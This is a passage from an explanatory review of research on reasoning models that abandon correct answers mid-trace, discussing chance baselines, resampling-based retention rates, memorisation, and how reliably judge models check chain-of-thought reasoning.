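Repetition also lowers the baseline. Dang and colleagues found that their trained models increasingly produced the same solution on every attempt, so k attempts amounted to a few different guesses. The same thing can happen within a trace when a model returns to an answer it has already considered. If a guesser with p = 0.1 names six candidates but only three are separate guesses, the chance of a hit is 27.1%, not 46.9%, and the baseline falls from 36.9% to 17.1%. The relevant k is therefore the number of separate guesses, which can be far smaller than the number of sentences in the trace.

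Forced answers are an extreme case of this. Caldarella and colleagues forced an average of about 126 answers per Qwen3 trace on GPQA, where each question has four options. These answers are far from independent, since each is forced from a prefix that repeats all the text of the one before and adds a line. If they were independent, even random guessing would hit the right option on practically every question.

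Eliminating options makes a search more likely to hit the correct answer. On a question with four options, three independent random guesses include the right one 57.8% of the time, while three different guesses include it 75% of the time. If the guesser then settles on one of its three guesses at random, it is right on 25% of questions in both cases, but it abandons the correct option on 50% of questions when the guesses are all different, compared with 32.8% when they are independent. A reasoning model that works through the options one by one is probably closer to the guesser that eliminates.

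### Which guessing rate is the right one

The value of p used so far has been invented. A researcher could get a real one from at least three reasonable sources, which give very different baselines.

One estimate of how often search alone would hit the correct answer is the accuracy of uniform guessing, which is 25% on GPQA and 0.1% on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Another is the model's accuracy when it is forced to answer without reasoning. The last is its accuracy over fresh full attempts, in which it reasons from the start each time.

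The table lists Qwen3's accuracies from Caldarella and colleagues' experiments and shows how often three or six independent guesses at each accuracy would include the correct answer. The last column is Qwen3's oracle-stopping score.

| Benchmark and source of p | p | Correct answer within 3 guesses | Correct answer within 6 guesses | Observed in Qwen3's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, uniform guessing | 25.0% | 57.8% | 82.2% | 77.9% |
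| GPQA, no reasoning | 37.0% | 75.0% | 93.7% | 77.9% |
| GPQA, full attempts | 55.8% | 91.4% | 99.3% | 77.9% |
| AIME 2025, uniform guessing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 91.7% |
| AIME 2025, no reasoning | 25.0% | 57.8% | 82.2% | 91.7% |
| AIME 2025, full attempts | 58.3% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 91.7% |

All these figures use the average p, so they overstate what luck would do. Even so, they show how much depends on the choice.

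Uniform guessing can't explain the AIME result, since a model that picked numbers at random would almost never hit the answer. But this shows only that the model has some knowledge relevant to the question. It might know, for example, that the answer must be even and below 100, and still be guessing among the remaining numbers. Uniform guessing is harder to rule out on GPQA, because six random guesses would do better than Qwen3's traces did.

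Fresh full attempts have the opposite fault as a baseline. The model in the BALL example ends on 12 in 40% of its attempts. Six attempts would include 12 more than 95% of the time, so this baseline would attribute nearly every appearance of 12 to chance. Yet many of those attempts may contain the halving argument, which is a proof. A model's full accuracy includes everything it can work out, so subtracting it treats real ability as luck. The baseline can still show whether one long trace finds the answer more often than several fresh starts would.

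The snap guess is the most useful of these sources for judging abandoned answers because it separates what the model could answer immediately from what the reasoning added. Matching Qwen3's 77.9% on GPQA would take about 3.3 independent snap guesses, and matching its 91.7% on AIME would take about 8.7. For InternS1, the other text-only model, the numbers are 4.0 and 10.9. Three or four changes of mind in a GPQA trace seem quite possible, since Datta and colleagues found about three brief flips per trace in similar models. Nine or eleven separate guesses on AIME seem less plausible, and the real number needed is even higher because p varies between problems. On these figures, luck could account for most of the GPQA result but probably not all of the AIME result.

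A single forced answer per question is not enough to estimate the snap-guess rate. If the model always takes the most probable next word, it gives the same answer each time, so the estimate of p is always 0 or 1. A researcher would need to sample perhaps 50 or 100 short answers to each question, which would also show which wrong answers the model favours.

### Memorised answers

A model that gets a quarter of AIME problems right without writing out any steps may be doing a surprising amount of calculation internally. It may also have memorized some of the answers, because past competition problems and their solutions are widely available online. Liu and colleagues built the benchmark LiveMathBench partly to limit the effect of leaked problems.

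Memory makes p vary widely between problems. The model has nearly a 100% chance on a problem it remembers and perhaps almost none on the others, so the average again overstates luck. Memory also makes it harder to tell a guess from knowledge. For example, a model might write a half-remembered correct answer, 204, fail to derive it, and end on 212 after an arithmetic slip. The 204 is not a chance hit, because memory led the model to favour it. The model may well know the answer if knowledge means reliably producing it, but not if knowledge requires justification, because nothing in the trace supports 204.

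Testing the model on problems written after its training would rule out remembered answers. Changing the numbers in old problems would work nearly as well, because a remembered answer would then be wrong. If snap guesses were right on far fewer of the changed problems, much of the original 25% came from memory.

### Explorers and late landers

The baseline also assumes that every candidate is equally likely to be right, regardless of its position in the trace. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check this. The researchers, a different group from the one that trained classifiers on models' activations, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide traces into sub-thoughts, each of which had to be a complete step that states an answer. They then drew a graph for each trace, with one node for each distinct answer and links showing whether the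 model next verified the answer, corrected it, or returned to an earlier one.

They did this for four large open models and found two patterns in traces with at least three distinct answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest of the four, showed the *Explorer* pattern, in which nearly every answer the model tries has some real chance of being right. The other three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, showed the *Late Landing* pattern, in which the early answers are almost never right and the correct answer is concentrated at the last node.

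Traces often contained few distinct answers. On one set of date problems, 25.9% of the largest model's traces contained exactly two, and the published graphs go up to six. A trace can have many more sub-thoughts than distinct answers because the model keeps checking answers it already has. This supports using a small k in the baseline, even for long traces.

Late Landing breaks the assumption of equal chances. Suppose a trace has three distinct answers, with a 3% chance that the first is correct, 5% for the second and 80% for the third, the final answer. Only one of them can be correct, so the model abandons a correct answer 8% of the time. A baseline with three independent candidates at 80% each would predict 19.2%. For a model like this, the simple formula predicts more abandoned correct answers from chance alone than actually occur.

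The Explorer pattern looks more like the guesser in the formula, but it doesn't follow the formula exactly either. If a model guessed without bias among equally good candidates, its accuracy would be the same wherever a trace stopped. On the date problems (such as finding the date 3,674 days after 26 February 1068), Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy fell from 63.25% after eight sub-thoughts to 52.87% at the end of its full reasoning. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a Late Landing model, fell only from 84.76% to 83.84%.

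A stopping rule that needs no answer key gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues ended the reasoning once the model had checked the same answer twice in a row. Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy rose to 62.23%, and its output shrank by about half. Most other usable rules have failed to raise accuracy, so this is some of the better evidence that a model can abandon answers it had reason to keep. But it comes from a single task, and the same rule cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 68.90%. Gemini's instructions for dividing up the traces also included the correct answer, which could have affected where it drew the boundaries.

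The pattern is an average over many questions, so it can't show whether a particular correct answer was lucky. An Explorer might solve half the problems early and then abandon some of its correct answers, or it might spread its guesses evenly. Either behavior would put correct answers at every node. Telling them apart requires sampling new continuations of the individual trace from the point where the correct answer appeared.

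### Does free-form abandonment rule out chance?

Caldarella and colleagues argue that early correct answers are not a product of chance. They tested image models on multiple-choice questions and on free-form questions, which give no list of options. Among the questions that a model got right at some point in its trace, it later lost the correct answer on 11% of the multiple-choice questions and 24% of the free-form ones. They reason that if the losses were random fluctuations, they should be at least as common on multiple-choice questions, because it is easier to hit the correct one of four options by accident.

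A guesser is more likely to hit the correct answer by chance on a multiple-choice question than on a free-form one, but it is also more likely to hit it again at the end. With four options, a guesser that has already named the correct one has a 25% chance of naming it again with its last guess. On a free-form question, that chance might be only 5%. The table shows the calculation for six independent guesses.

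| Question format | Chance per guess | Correct at some point | Abandoned, as a share of all questions | Abandoned, as a share of questions correct at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | 25% | 82.2% | 57.2% | 69.6% |
| Free-form | 5% | 26.5% | 21.5% | 81.1% |

The 11% and 24% are shares of the questions answered correctly at some point. On that measure, the guesser loses more correct answers on free-form questions than on multiple choice, because a guesser that has hit the correct answer is less likely to end on it when each guess has a lower chance of being correct. This holds for any number of guesses above one, as long as the number is the same for both formats. The observed difference is therefore in the direction that guessing predicts. The argument is right that the guesser loses more on multiple choice only when the losses are counted as a share of all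 questions.

The losses in the table are far larger than the real 11% and 24%, so the models were not guessing on every question. But they could have been guessing on all the questions where they lost a correct answer. For example, a model might know the answers to 81% of the multiple-choice questions, never abandon them, and make six random guesses at each of the other questions. It would then lose the correct answer on 11% of the questions it got right at some point. If it also knew the answers to 52% of the free-form questions and made six guesses at each of the others, with a 10% chance of being right each time, it would lose 24%. These match the real percentages, even though every correct answer the model abandoned was a lucky guess.

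The two sets of questions also differ in difficulty. Caldarella and colleagues combined several benchmarks and note that the largest losses came on the harder ones, such as MathVision and MathVerse. Harder questions tend to have longer traces, which leave more room for guesses. DualMind-VLM, for instance, averaged 3.7 steps on the multiple-choice questions of AI2D and 19.5 on MathVerse. The problem is worse in the experiments with text-only models, where the multiple-choice questions came from GPQA and the free-form ones from AIME, so comparing the formats also means comparing a science test with a mathematics competition.

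Free-form questions may also leave a model choosing among only a few likely answers, so search could hit the correct one more often than the number of possible answers suggests. For example, a model that miscounts leap years in a date problem will often be wrong by only a day or two, so it may be choosing among three or four neighbouring dates.

A fairer test would give the same model the same questions with and without the answer options. It would still need a guessing rate for each format to support any conclusion about luck.

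### What a full correction would need

None of the teams whose counts run from about 3% to 33% appears to have subtracted a full chance baseline. Caldarella and colleagues plot pass@k next to oracle stopping to show that correct answers are often present before the end of a trace, but they don't use it to estimate how many would be there by luck. Guan and colleagues' check on the number of answers per cut addresses measurement noise, but it does not show whether the model guessed the answer.

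A full correction would start by sampling many snap guesses for each question to estimate the probability of the correct answer and of each common wrong one. The researcher would then count the distinct candidates in each trace and simulate a guesser that draws the same number of different answers from that question's distribution. The share of simulated traces that contain the correct answer is the chance rate. If real traces contain the correct answer more often than that, guessing can't explain the difference. Sampling these short answers would cost little compared with generating the long traces that these studies already use.

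Multiple-choice questions with four options allow a simpler check that needs no estimate of p. For traces that end on a wrong option, the check counts how often the model favoured each of the other three options earlier. If its earlier choices were random, it should have favoured the correct option about as often as either of the remaining wrong ones. Favouring the correct option clearly more often would show a preference for the right answer before the model abandoned it. The check could miss a real preference, because question writers often include one especially tempting wrong option that may draw the model away from the correct one.

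## Resampling from the point where the correct answer appeared

Even a good chance baseline can't show whether the 12 in one trace about BALL was lucky, because it describes a whole set of traces. Resampling tests a single trace by having the model continue it many times from the point where the correct answer appeared, with new random choices each time. The share of continuations that end on that answer is the *retention rate*.

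For BALL, the prefix ends just after the model halves 24 and states 12. If 19 of 20 new continuations end on 12, the original trace, which went on to 18, was a rare slip. If only 2 of 20 do, the model usually abandons 12 after that point, and the original trace was typical.

### Accuracy if stopped and accuracy if continued

Zhou and colleagues define the *commitment* as the chance that the model answers correctly if it stops now, and the *verdict* as the chance that its final answer is correct if it continues. Forcing an answer estimates the commitment, and sampling continuations estimates the verdict. The retention rate therefore estimates the verdict at a point where the forced answer is correct. If the model always answers 12 when stopped after the halving argument, but only 60% of continuations end on 12, continuing from there lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points.

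Zhou and colleagues prove that the verdict can't drift in a predictable direction, because it already averages over everything the model might do next, including abandoning 12. Similarly, a weather forecaster who expects to lower a forecast tomorrow should lower it today. Many classifiers that read a model's activations predict whether the trace will end correctly. They estimate only the verdict, so they can't show by themselves whether continuing helps.

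### Why resampling only the failures misleads

One method is to collect traces in which a model abandoned a correct answer and resample from the point where that answer appeared. This shows how likely the model was to keep those answers. It is a poor guide to how often the model abandons correct answers overall, because the selected traces over-represent points where abandonment was likely.

Suppose 100 traces have each reached a correct answer. The true retention rate from that point is 99% for 90 of them and 50% for the other 10, so the average is about 94%. About six traces will end wrong, five of them from the group of 10. If a researcher resamples only the failures, the average retention rate will be about 57%, and the model will seem to lose correct answers nearly half the time.

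Selecting traces by outcome also distorts any graph of how a model's chance of answering correctly changes during a trace. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (CoT is chain of thought, the written reasoning), Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the verdict the *potential* of a prefix, defined as the probability that a continuation from it ends correctly. They prove that among traces that end correctly, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. The same argument, applied to the probability of failure, shows that among traces that end wrong, the average potential never rises.

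For example, a model might have a 50% chance of solving a problem. After one paragraph of reasoning, half of its traces have an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance, so the average is still 50%. But four-fifths of the traces that end wrong passed through the 20% state, so the average chance among those traces was 32% after that paragraph. A graph of the failures alone would show the model's chances dropping from 50% to 32%, although the paragraph did no harm on average.

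### What happened at 379 correct points

Zhou and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing points without regard to how each trace ended. In each of their 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces on MATH-500, they took the first point within the first 2,048 tokens where the forced answer was correct, if there was one. This gave 379 points. From each one they sampled four new continuations, with the original settings and the rest of the 4,096-token limit.

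The continuations ended on a correct answer 96.4% of the time. The forced answer was correct at every point, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations were correct at 348 of the points, one was wrong at 18, and at least two were wrong at the remaining 13. Those 13 points account for about two-thirds of the wrong continuations.

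Four continuations are too few to establish the retention rate at any one point. If the true rate is 84%, all four will keep the answer about half the time, so some of the 348 points may be less stable than they look. The average is much more reliable because it comes from more than 1,500 continuations.

Twelve of the 379 points came from traces that had originally ended in a wrong answer. Only 47.9% of the new continuations from these points kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% from the other points. Resampling only the failed traces would have given the lower figure and missed more than half of the wrong continuations, since about 30 of the roughly 55 started from traces that had originally ended correctly.

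The 47.9% averages very different cases. In an earlier experiment, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each of the same twelve points, and 48 of the 96 ended correctly. At twelve comparison points from traces that had ended correctly, 94 of 96 did. In another experiment, they drew 16 immediate answers at each point, which shows how consistently the model would have answered correctly if stopped there. The table combines the results of the two experiments.

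| Problem number in MATH-500 | Correct immediate answers, out of 16 drawn | Correct new continuations, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100% | 6 |
| 120 | 100% | 7 |
| 326 | 100% | 1 |
| 493 | 100% | 8 |
| 238 | 94% | 7 |
| 274 | 94% | 8 |
| 398 | 94% | 6 |
| 128 | 81% | 0 |
| 126 | 62% | 2 |
| 381 | 56% | 0 |
| 9 | 38% | 1 |
| 382 | 38% | 2 |

At each of the twelve points, the model kept the correct answer in either at most two or at least six of the eight continuations. At six points, it gave the correct answer nearly every time when stopped and usually kept it when it continued. The original abandonment at these points was an unlucky run, and it seems fair to say that the model had the answer. At five others, it answered less consistently when stopped and nearly always lost the correct answer when it continued. At the remaining point, in Problem 326, it answered correctly all 16 times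 when stopped but kept the answer in only one of eight continuations. Twelve points are too few for firm conclusions, and nobody predicted this pattern in advance, but it suggests that some abandoned correct answers reflect knowledge and others chance.

"Abandoned" is also too strong a word for many of these losses, because the model was often still searching when it ran out of tokens and had not settled on a rival answer. Of the 96 continuations from the twelve failing points, 85 reached the token limit unfinished, so the researchers had to force an answer. In the experiment with the 16 immediate answers, they also let continuations run for 4,096 further tokens without forcing an answer, and 76% gave none.

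These results all come from one small model on mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues measured how often other models of up to 8 billion parameters abandon correct answers, but did not repeat the 379-point experiment on them. In other studies, accuracy fell much further on multiple-choice science and programming, so the 3.6-point figure may not carry over to those tasks.

### The same problems lose their answers repeatedly

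To test whether abandoning a correct answer depends on the problem, Zhou and colleagues also ran the model eight times from scratch on each of the 367 harder problems. It abandoned a correct answer in 100 of the 2,936 traces (3.4%). If the chance were 3.4% on every problem, the number of such traces per problem would follow a binomial distribution, and about 89 problems would have at least one. Only 57 did, and the variance was 2.6 times the binomial value. On five problems, the model abandoned a correct answer in at least five of the eight traces, though no such problems would be expected under the binomial distribution. The ten most affected problems accounted for 40% of the abandoned answers.

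The original traces suggest the same thing. On problems where the original trace abandoned a correct answer, 23.8% of the fresh traces did so too, compared with 2.1% on problems where the original trace kept it. Still, differences between problems account for only about a quarter of the variation, and the rest comes from differences between runs on the same problem.

This pattern rules out a uniform rate of slips, but it fits both knowledge and chance as explanations of abandoned answers. A model that knows how to count the arrangements of BALL but regularly falls for the objection about adjacent Ls would repeatedly abandon 12. A model that guesses would also abandon correct answers mostly on certain problems, those where, as the chance baseline shows, it is good enough to reach the answer but not to end on it.

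The losses also limit what better stopping could achieve. On the harder problems, 255 of the 367 traces supplied one of the 379 points, and continuing from those points lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average. Stopping at all of them would therefore raise accuracy by about 2.9 percentage points. This is consistent with the oracle gains of 1.8 and 2.5 percentage points that Zhou and colleagues found for their two main models. Both oracle gains are uncertain, with intervals of 0 to 4.5 and 0 to 6.2, but for these models even perfect knowledge of when to stop would add only a few percentage points.

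### Challenging a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the model abandon correct answers. At 96 of the 379 points, chosen at random, they inserted a one-sentence claim that the answer was incorrect because of an earlier mistake. This had almost no effect. The model still gave the correct answer 91.7% of the time when stopped immediately, and 95.8% of its continuations ended correctly, compared with 94.8% without the inserted sentence.

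A more specific challenge had a large but brief effect. At 90 of the points, they inserted a hint saying that a recheck had shown a particular wrong answer to be correct. For 60 points this was the wrong answer the model gave most often on that problem, and for the other 30 it was the correct answer plus one. When stopped right after the hint, the model gave the correct answer 32.2% of the time and the suggested wrong answer 64.4%. When it continued, 93.6% of continuations ended with the correct answer, almost the same as the 94.4% without the hint, and 5.0% ended with the suggested one.

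At most points where the correct answer appeared, the model would have answered correctly anyway, so the experiment shows what a firmly held answer looks like but provides little evidence about weakly held ones. It also shows that a forced answer often repeats the last answer in the trace, so it would probably repeat a lucky guess too.

### Reversals at random stopping points

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of loss in more subjects in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, testing five open models of up to about 20 billion parameters on mathematics, science, programming and factual questions. They first replayed a set of stopping methods on the same traces. Whenever one method stopped at a correct answer, they checked how often methods that stopped later got a wrong one. On MATH-500, this rate ranged from 1.57% to 5.22% across the models. Rates were higher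 on other tasks, such as 13.33% for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA-Diamond and 20.59% for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, which asks for a yes-or-no judgement.

Some of that rate must be noise. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will sometimes be correct at one stop, and half of its later answers will then be wrong. The positions also depended on the stopping methods, which could favour certain points.

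Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second test at random positions, sampling eight answers at each one. The test covered 30 problems from AIME 2026 and between 128 and 196 questions from each of four other benchmarks. Their null hypothesis was that a model's chance of answering correctly never decreases as a trace gets longer. For each trace, they found the never-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fit the observed results and simulated how much the results would vary around it by chance.

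In every setting, the observed results departed further from the never-decreasing pattern than the simulations did. To measure the size of this departure, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the drop in accuracy from the earlier to the later stop over every pair of stops in a trace, counting a rise as zero. They then subtracted the average drop in the simulations. The difference was 1.17 percentage points overall and 3.55 for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

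These effects are small compared with the noise. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at both of two stops, eight answers at each will show an average drop of 9.8 points by chance. The correction for noise may also be too small, because the best-fitting sequence treats accidental rises as real. In this example, simulations from the fitted sequences would show an average drop of only about 7 points, leaving an excess of nearly 3 points with no real reversal. The error shrinks when a trace has more stops, and some of the paper's traces needed as many as 512 answers, so it may not explain the whole result, but it could explain part of an average as small as 1.17.

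Even a real reversal doesn't show that the model knew the answer earlier. A fall in the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 30% counts as a reversal, although the model was more likely to be wrong than right both times. These averages also don't separate traces that had reached a correct answer from traces that never did, so they can't be compared directly with the loss of 3.6 points at the 379 correct points. For computing reasons, the test covered only a sample of the questions and models.

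### How a model's chances change before the answer

A retention rate is measured by resampling from the correct answer, but resampling from earlier points in the trace can also show whether the answer was lucky. Bachmann and colleagues measured the potential of prefixes throughout a trace, typically by sampling 128 continuations at each point. They studied six models on AIME 2024 and included only traces that ended correctly, on problems that the model sometimes failed.

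Depending on the model, Bachmann and colleagues classed between 15% and 45% of these traces as rising steadily. Between 5% and 41% contained a sharp drop, which they call a tangent. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B tried an inequality that did not settle the problem, and its chance of success fell sharply, but it recovered and answered correctly. All the traces ended correctly, so a drop partway through evidently does not guarantee failure. Bachmann and colleagues associate tangents with reasoning models that discard correct answers, but their figures are mixed. Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model, had tangents in 40% of its traces, while the reasoning model Qwen3-32B had them in only 18%.

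In some traces, the potential stayed near zero almost to the end and then jumped. Bachmann and colleagues connect these late jumps mainly with guessing. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote at length without improving its chances, then gave the correct answer, 80, while stating in its output that its reasoning didn't support the number. Late jumps occurred in 20% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10% of those from Qwen3-0.6B and none from Qwen3-32B. Lucky guesses therefore make up a real share of the correct answers that small models give to hard problems.

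Researchers could apply the same measurement to an abandoned correct answer. If the model's chance of ending on 12 rises while it writes the halving argument, the argument is helping. If the chance stays low until the model writes 12 and then jumps, the model may have guessed. But a late jump can also come from a simple calculation that the model often gets wrong, as in the trace with the unsuccessful inequality, where the model had already done the difficult part of the problem. The shape of the curve alone can't distinguish that from a guess.

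### Continuing compared with starting again

A high retention rate may only mean that the problem is easy for the model. If 97% of fresh attempts at BALL end on 12, a 97% retention rate doesn't show that the prefix made a difference. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, controlled for this by comparing prefixes with new attempts that used the same total number of tokens.

The experiment used 89 problems from MATH and two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. For each of the 178 model-problem pairs, Bulut cut one trace at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations at each cut, with 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. Comparisons with attempts from scratch need to match the token count, because longer attempts can succeed more often whatever the prefix contains. On problems that Ministral could not solve almost immediately, the share it solved from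 scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192. Gemma's share stayed between 10% and 12%.

Only one of the 178 combinations passed a strict test of whether the prefix gave the model something that a fresh start could not. Continuations from the prefix had to succeed at least 75% of the time and beat equally long fresh attempts by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to solve the problem less than 75% of the time in fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens.

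Long prefixes still had some value. In 13 Ministral traces, continuations first reached the 75% threshold at the last cut. Nine of these allowed an exact comparison at equal token use, and continuing beat starting again in all nine, by a median of 31 points. But fresh attempts with a larger limit reached the threshold in 11 of the 13. Bulut concludes that the earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens and rarely made a new solution possible. The 31 points may be a little high, because these traces were included partly because their continuations succeeded.

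Bulut cut the traces at set positions whether or not a correct answer had appeared, so the experiment does not measure how well a model keeps one. Comparing continuations with fresh attempts would still be useful for abandoned answers. If 95% of continuations after the 12 end correctly and only 40% of equally long fresh attempts do, the prefix has helped, whether through its argument or just by stating the number. If both rates are 40%, reaching 12 did not change how often the model ended correctly. A retention rate below the fresh-start rate would mean that the prefix had lowered the model's chance of ending correctly, and that the model would do better to start again.

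### Interpreting the retention rate

If nearly all the resampled continuations keep the correct answer, the original trace was an exception, and the model reliably produces the answer from that point on. But this doesn't show how the model got the answer, because a model that reached it by luck and never questioned it would also keep it every time. Bachmann and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B solved more problems when it continued from the first 20% of a stronger model's trace, so a model can benefit from text that it could not have produced itself.

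One check is to resample from wrong candidates as well. If 95% of continuations keep a correct 12 and 95% also keep a wrong 18, the model is keeping whatever it has written. If only 10% keep the 18, it can tell the two apart. The experiment with the wrong hint is some evidence against the first possibility, since the model rarely ended on the inserted answer, but the correct working was still in the prefix for it to return to.

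Middling rates are the easiest to misread, because a few continuations can't distinguish them from high or low ones. A model with a true 50% chance succeeds in at least three of four continuations 31% of the time. Bulut therefore doubled the number of attempts in 148 cases that had one to three successes out of four. With eight attempts, 55 cases had at most two successes, 38 had at least six, and 55 stayed in between. In the new attempts alone, 58% of the cases again had mixed results, so some cases do seem to have middling chances. For an abandoned answer, a stable rate of about 50% would suggest that the model leaned towards it without being settled. Whether that is more than chance depends on how often the model reaches the same answer from a fresh start.

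A low retention rate has at least three possible explanations. Suppose only 20% of the continuations after the 12 end on 12. The model may be guessing among five equally likely answers. It may favour 12 weakly, ending on it 20% of the time and on each of eight other answers 10% of the time. Or it may have a sound argument for 12 but abandon it in 80% of continuations after raising the objection about adjacent Ls. All three give the same retention rate, but only a guessing model has no reason to prefer 12.

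The wrong final answers can narrow down the explanation. A model that is guessing should spread them evenly over the other four options, and one with a weak preference for 12 should end on 12 more often than on any other answer. If nearly all the wrong continuations end on 18, the model probably makes the same mistake each time. But that pattern could come from a model that proved 12 and then rejected the proof, or from one that wrote 12 by luck, started again and made its usual mistake. Telling these apart requires reading what the model wrote before it reached 12.

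## Whether the answer was derived or only named

Resampling measures how often the model returns to 12, but it can't show what basis the model had for 12 when it first gave that answer. Any evidence of that basis is in the text just before the number, which a derivation check examines.

### Four ways for 12 to enter a trace

In the invented BALL trace, the model reaches 12 by a complete derivation, the halving argument. Luck is a poor explanation, because the model would have had to hit on every step of a sound argument in the right order. It goes wrong only afterwards, when it lets a faulty check overturn the result. A trace like this shows that the model can solve the problem but can't reliably tell a sound argument from a bad objection to it.

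Suppose instead that the model writes that there are 24 orderings, that the repeated L must divide this total by something, and that the answer is "probably 12". This partial derivation narrows the answer to seven values: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 12. The narrowing shows knowledge, but the choice of 12 may still be a guess, and a fair chance baseline would give that guess at least a one-in-seven chance of being right.

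A model can also suggest an answer before it has worked anything out, for example by writing "maybe 12" and then starting to count. The number might be a guess or a memory, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

An option that the model lists during elimination is even weaker evidence, unless the model gives reasons for rejecting the others. If the question offers 6, 12, 18 and 24, a model that gives sound reasons against 6, 18 and 24 has derived 12 by elimination, even if it never argues for 12 directly.

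*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that defined answer drift) offers labels that could help sort real traces this way. It divides a trace into short steps, gives each step one of eight labels, and links it to the earlier steps it depends on. "Reasoning" marks a step the model infers from earlier ones, "Fact" something it recalls, "Assumption" a premise that may be false, and "Restatement" a copy of earlier text. If the model derived 12, a chain of inferences would link the answer back to the question, while an option copied from the question would be labelled "Restatement".

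Pairs of human annotators agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89 for labels and 0.92 for links, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they disagreed about labels most often over whether a step counted as reasoning, which is the distinction that matters most for checking whether an answer was derived.

The same labels give some idea of how often a model's checks go wrong. When a model explicitly corrected one of its earlier steps, a judge model rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct, so checking helps on average. A faulty check that overturns a sound derivation, like the one in the BALL trace, would be among the other 16% of replacements.

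### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@k also requires the derivation in that attempt to be correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* to settle a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Models trained this way often beat the original base model on a single attempt but lose to it on pass@k when k is large. Some researchers concluded that the base model already had every correct line of reasoning and that training only made those lines more frequent. Wen and colleagues replied that the base model reaches many of its correct answers through faulty reasoning, and that pass@k counts those answers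 as correct.

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a question, and d of them have both the correct answer and reasoning that a judge model accepts. Then

CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k).

This is the standard estimate of pass@k with d in place of c, the number of correct answers. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts were correct and pass@2 was 46%. If the judge rejects the reasoning in one of those two, CoT-Pass@2 is 7/28, or 25%.

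Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution three times. On pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as k grew and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, and training brought no improvement on a benchmark with many physics questions.

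Some of the base model's solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In one AIME 2024 problem, each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The base model counted 20 suitable colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. The three errors cancel, so the model still got the correct probability, 115/256.

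In a problem about a tetrahedron, the base model wrote down several formulas, some of them wrong, then skipped the calculation and stated the correct answer, 104. These correct answers may be lucky guesses, or the model may have memorized them. Three errors that cancel exactly would be a strange coincidence, and the 2025 exam is the only one that Wen and colleagues say is newer than the base model's training data.

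### What the judge reacts to

The metric depends on a judge that notices bad reasoning. To test this, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made four damaged copies of each with simple text edits. In one copy they changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning. In another they deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the correct answer back at the end. In the other two they made the final answer wrong, either by changing it only at the end or by replacing the correct value with the same wrong number throughout. The table shows how often three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used, accepted each version.

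| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Original 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Wrong answer at the end only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning made almost no difference. The two larger judges rejected most solutions whose final answer contradicted the reasoning. They accepted more solutions when the wrong number appeared throughout, even though those versions contained more errors. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The original judge accepted most of the wrong answers.

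The result for a single changed number is a little less damning than it looks, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used each changed number. A judge might reasonably treat a wrong digit in a side calculation as a slip, but it couldn't reasonably treat a wrong final answer that way.

Taşaltı and colleagues then measured how much the judge changes the score. With 64 attempts per question, CoT-Pass@k was on average 19.7 points below pass@k for the older Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points below it for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. When they gave two Qwen3.5 models more tokens, pass@64 on the English AIME problems rose from 40.0% to 96.7%, and the gap between the two metrics was zero both before and after. On these models, CoT-Pass@k adds almost no information to pass@k. The largest of them has 9 billion parameters, so the gap could be different in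 much larger models.

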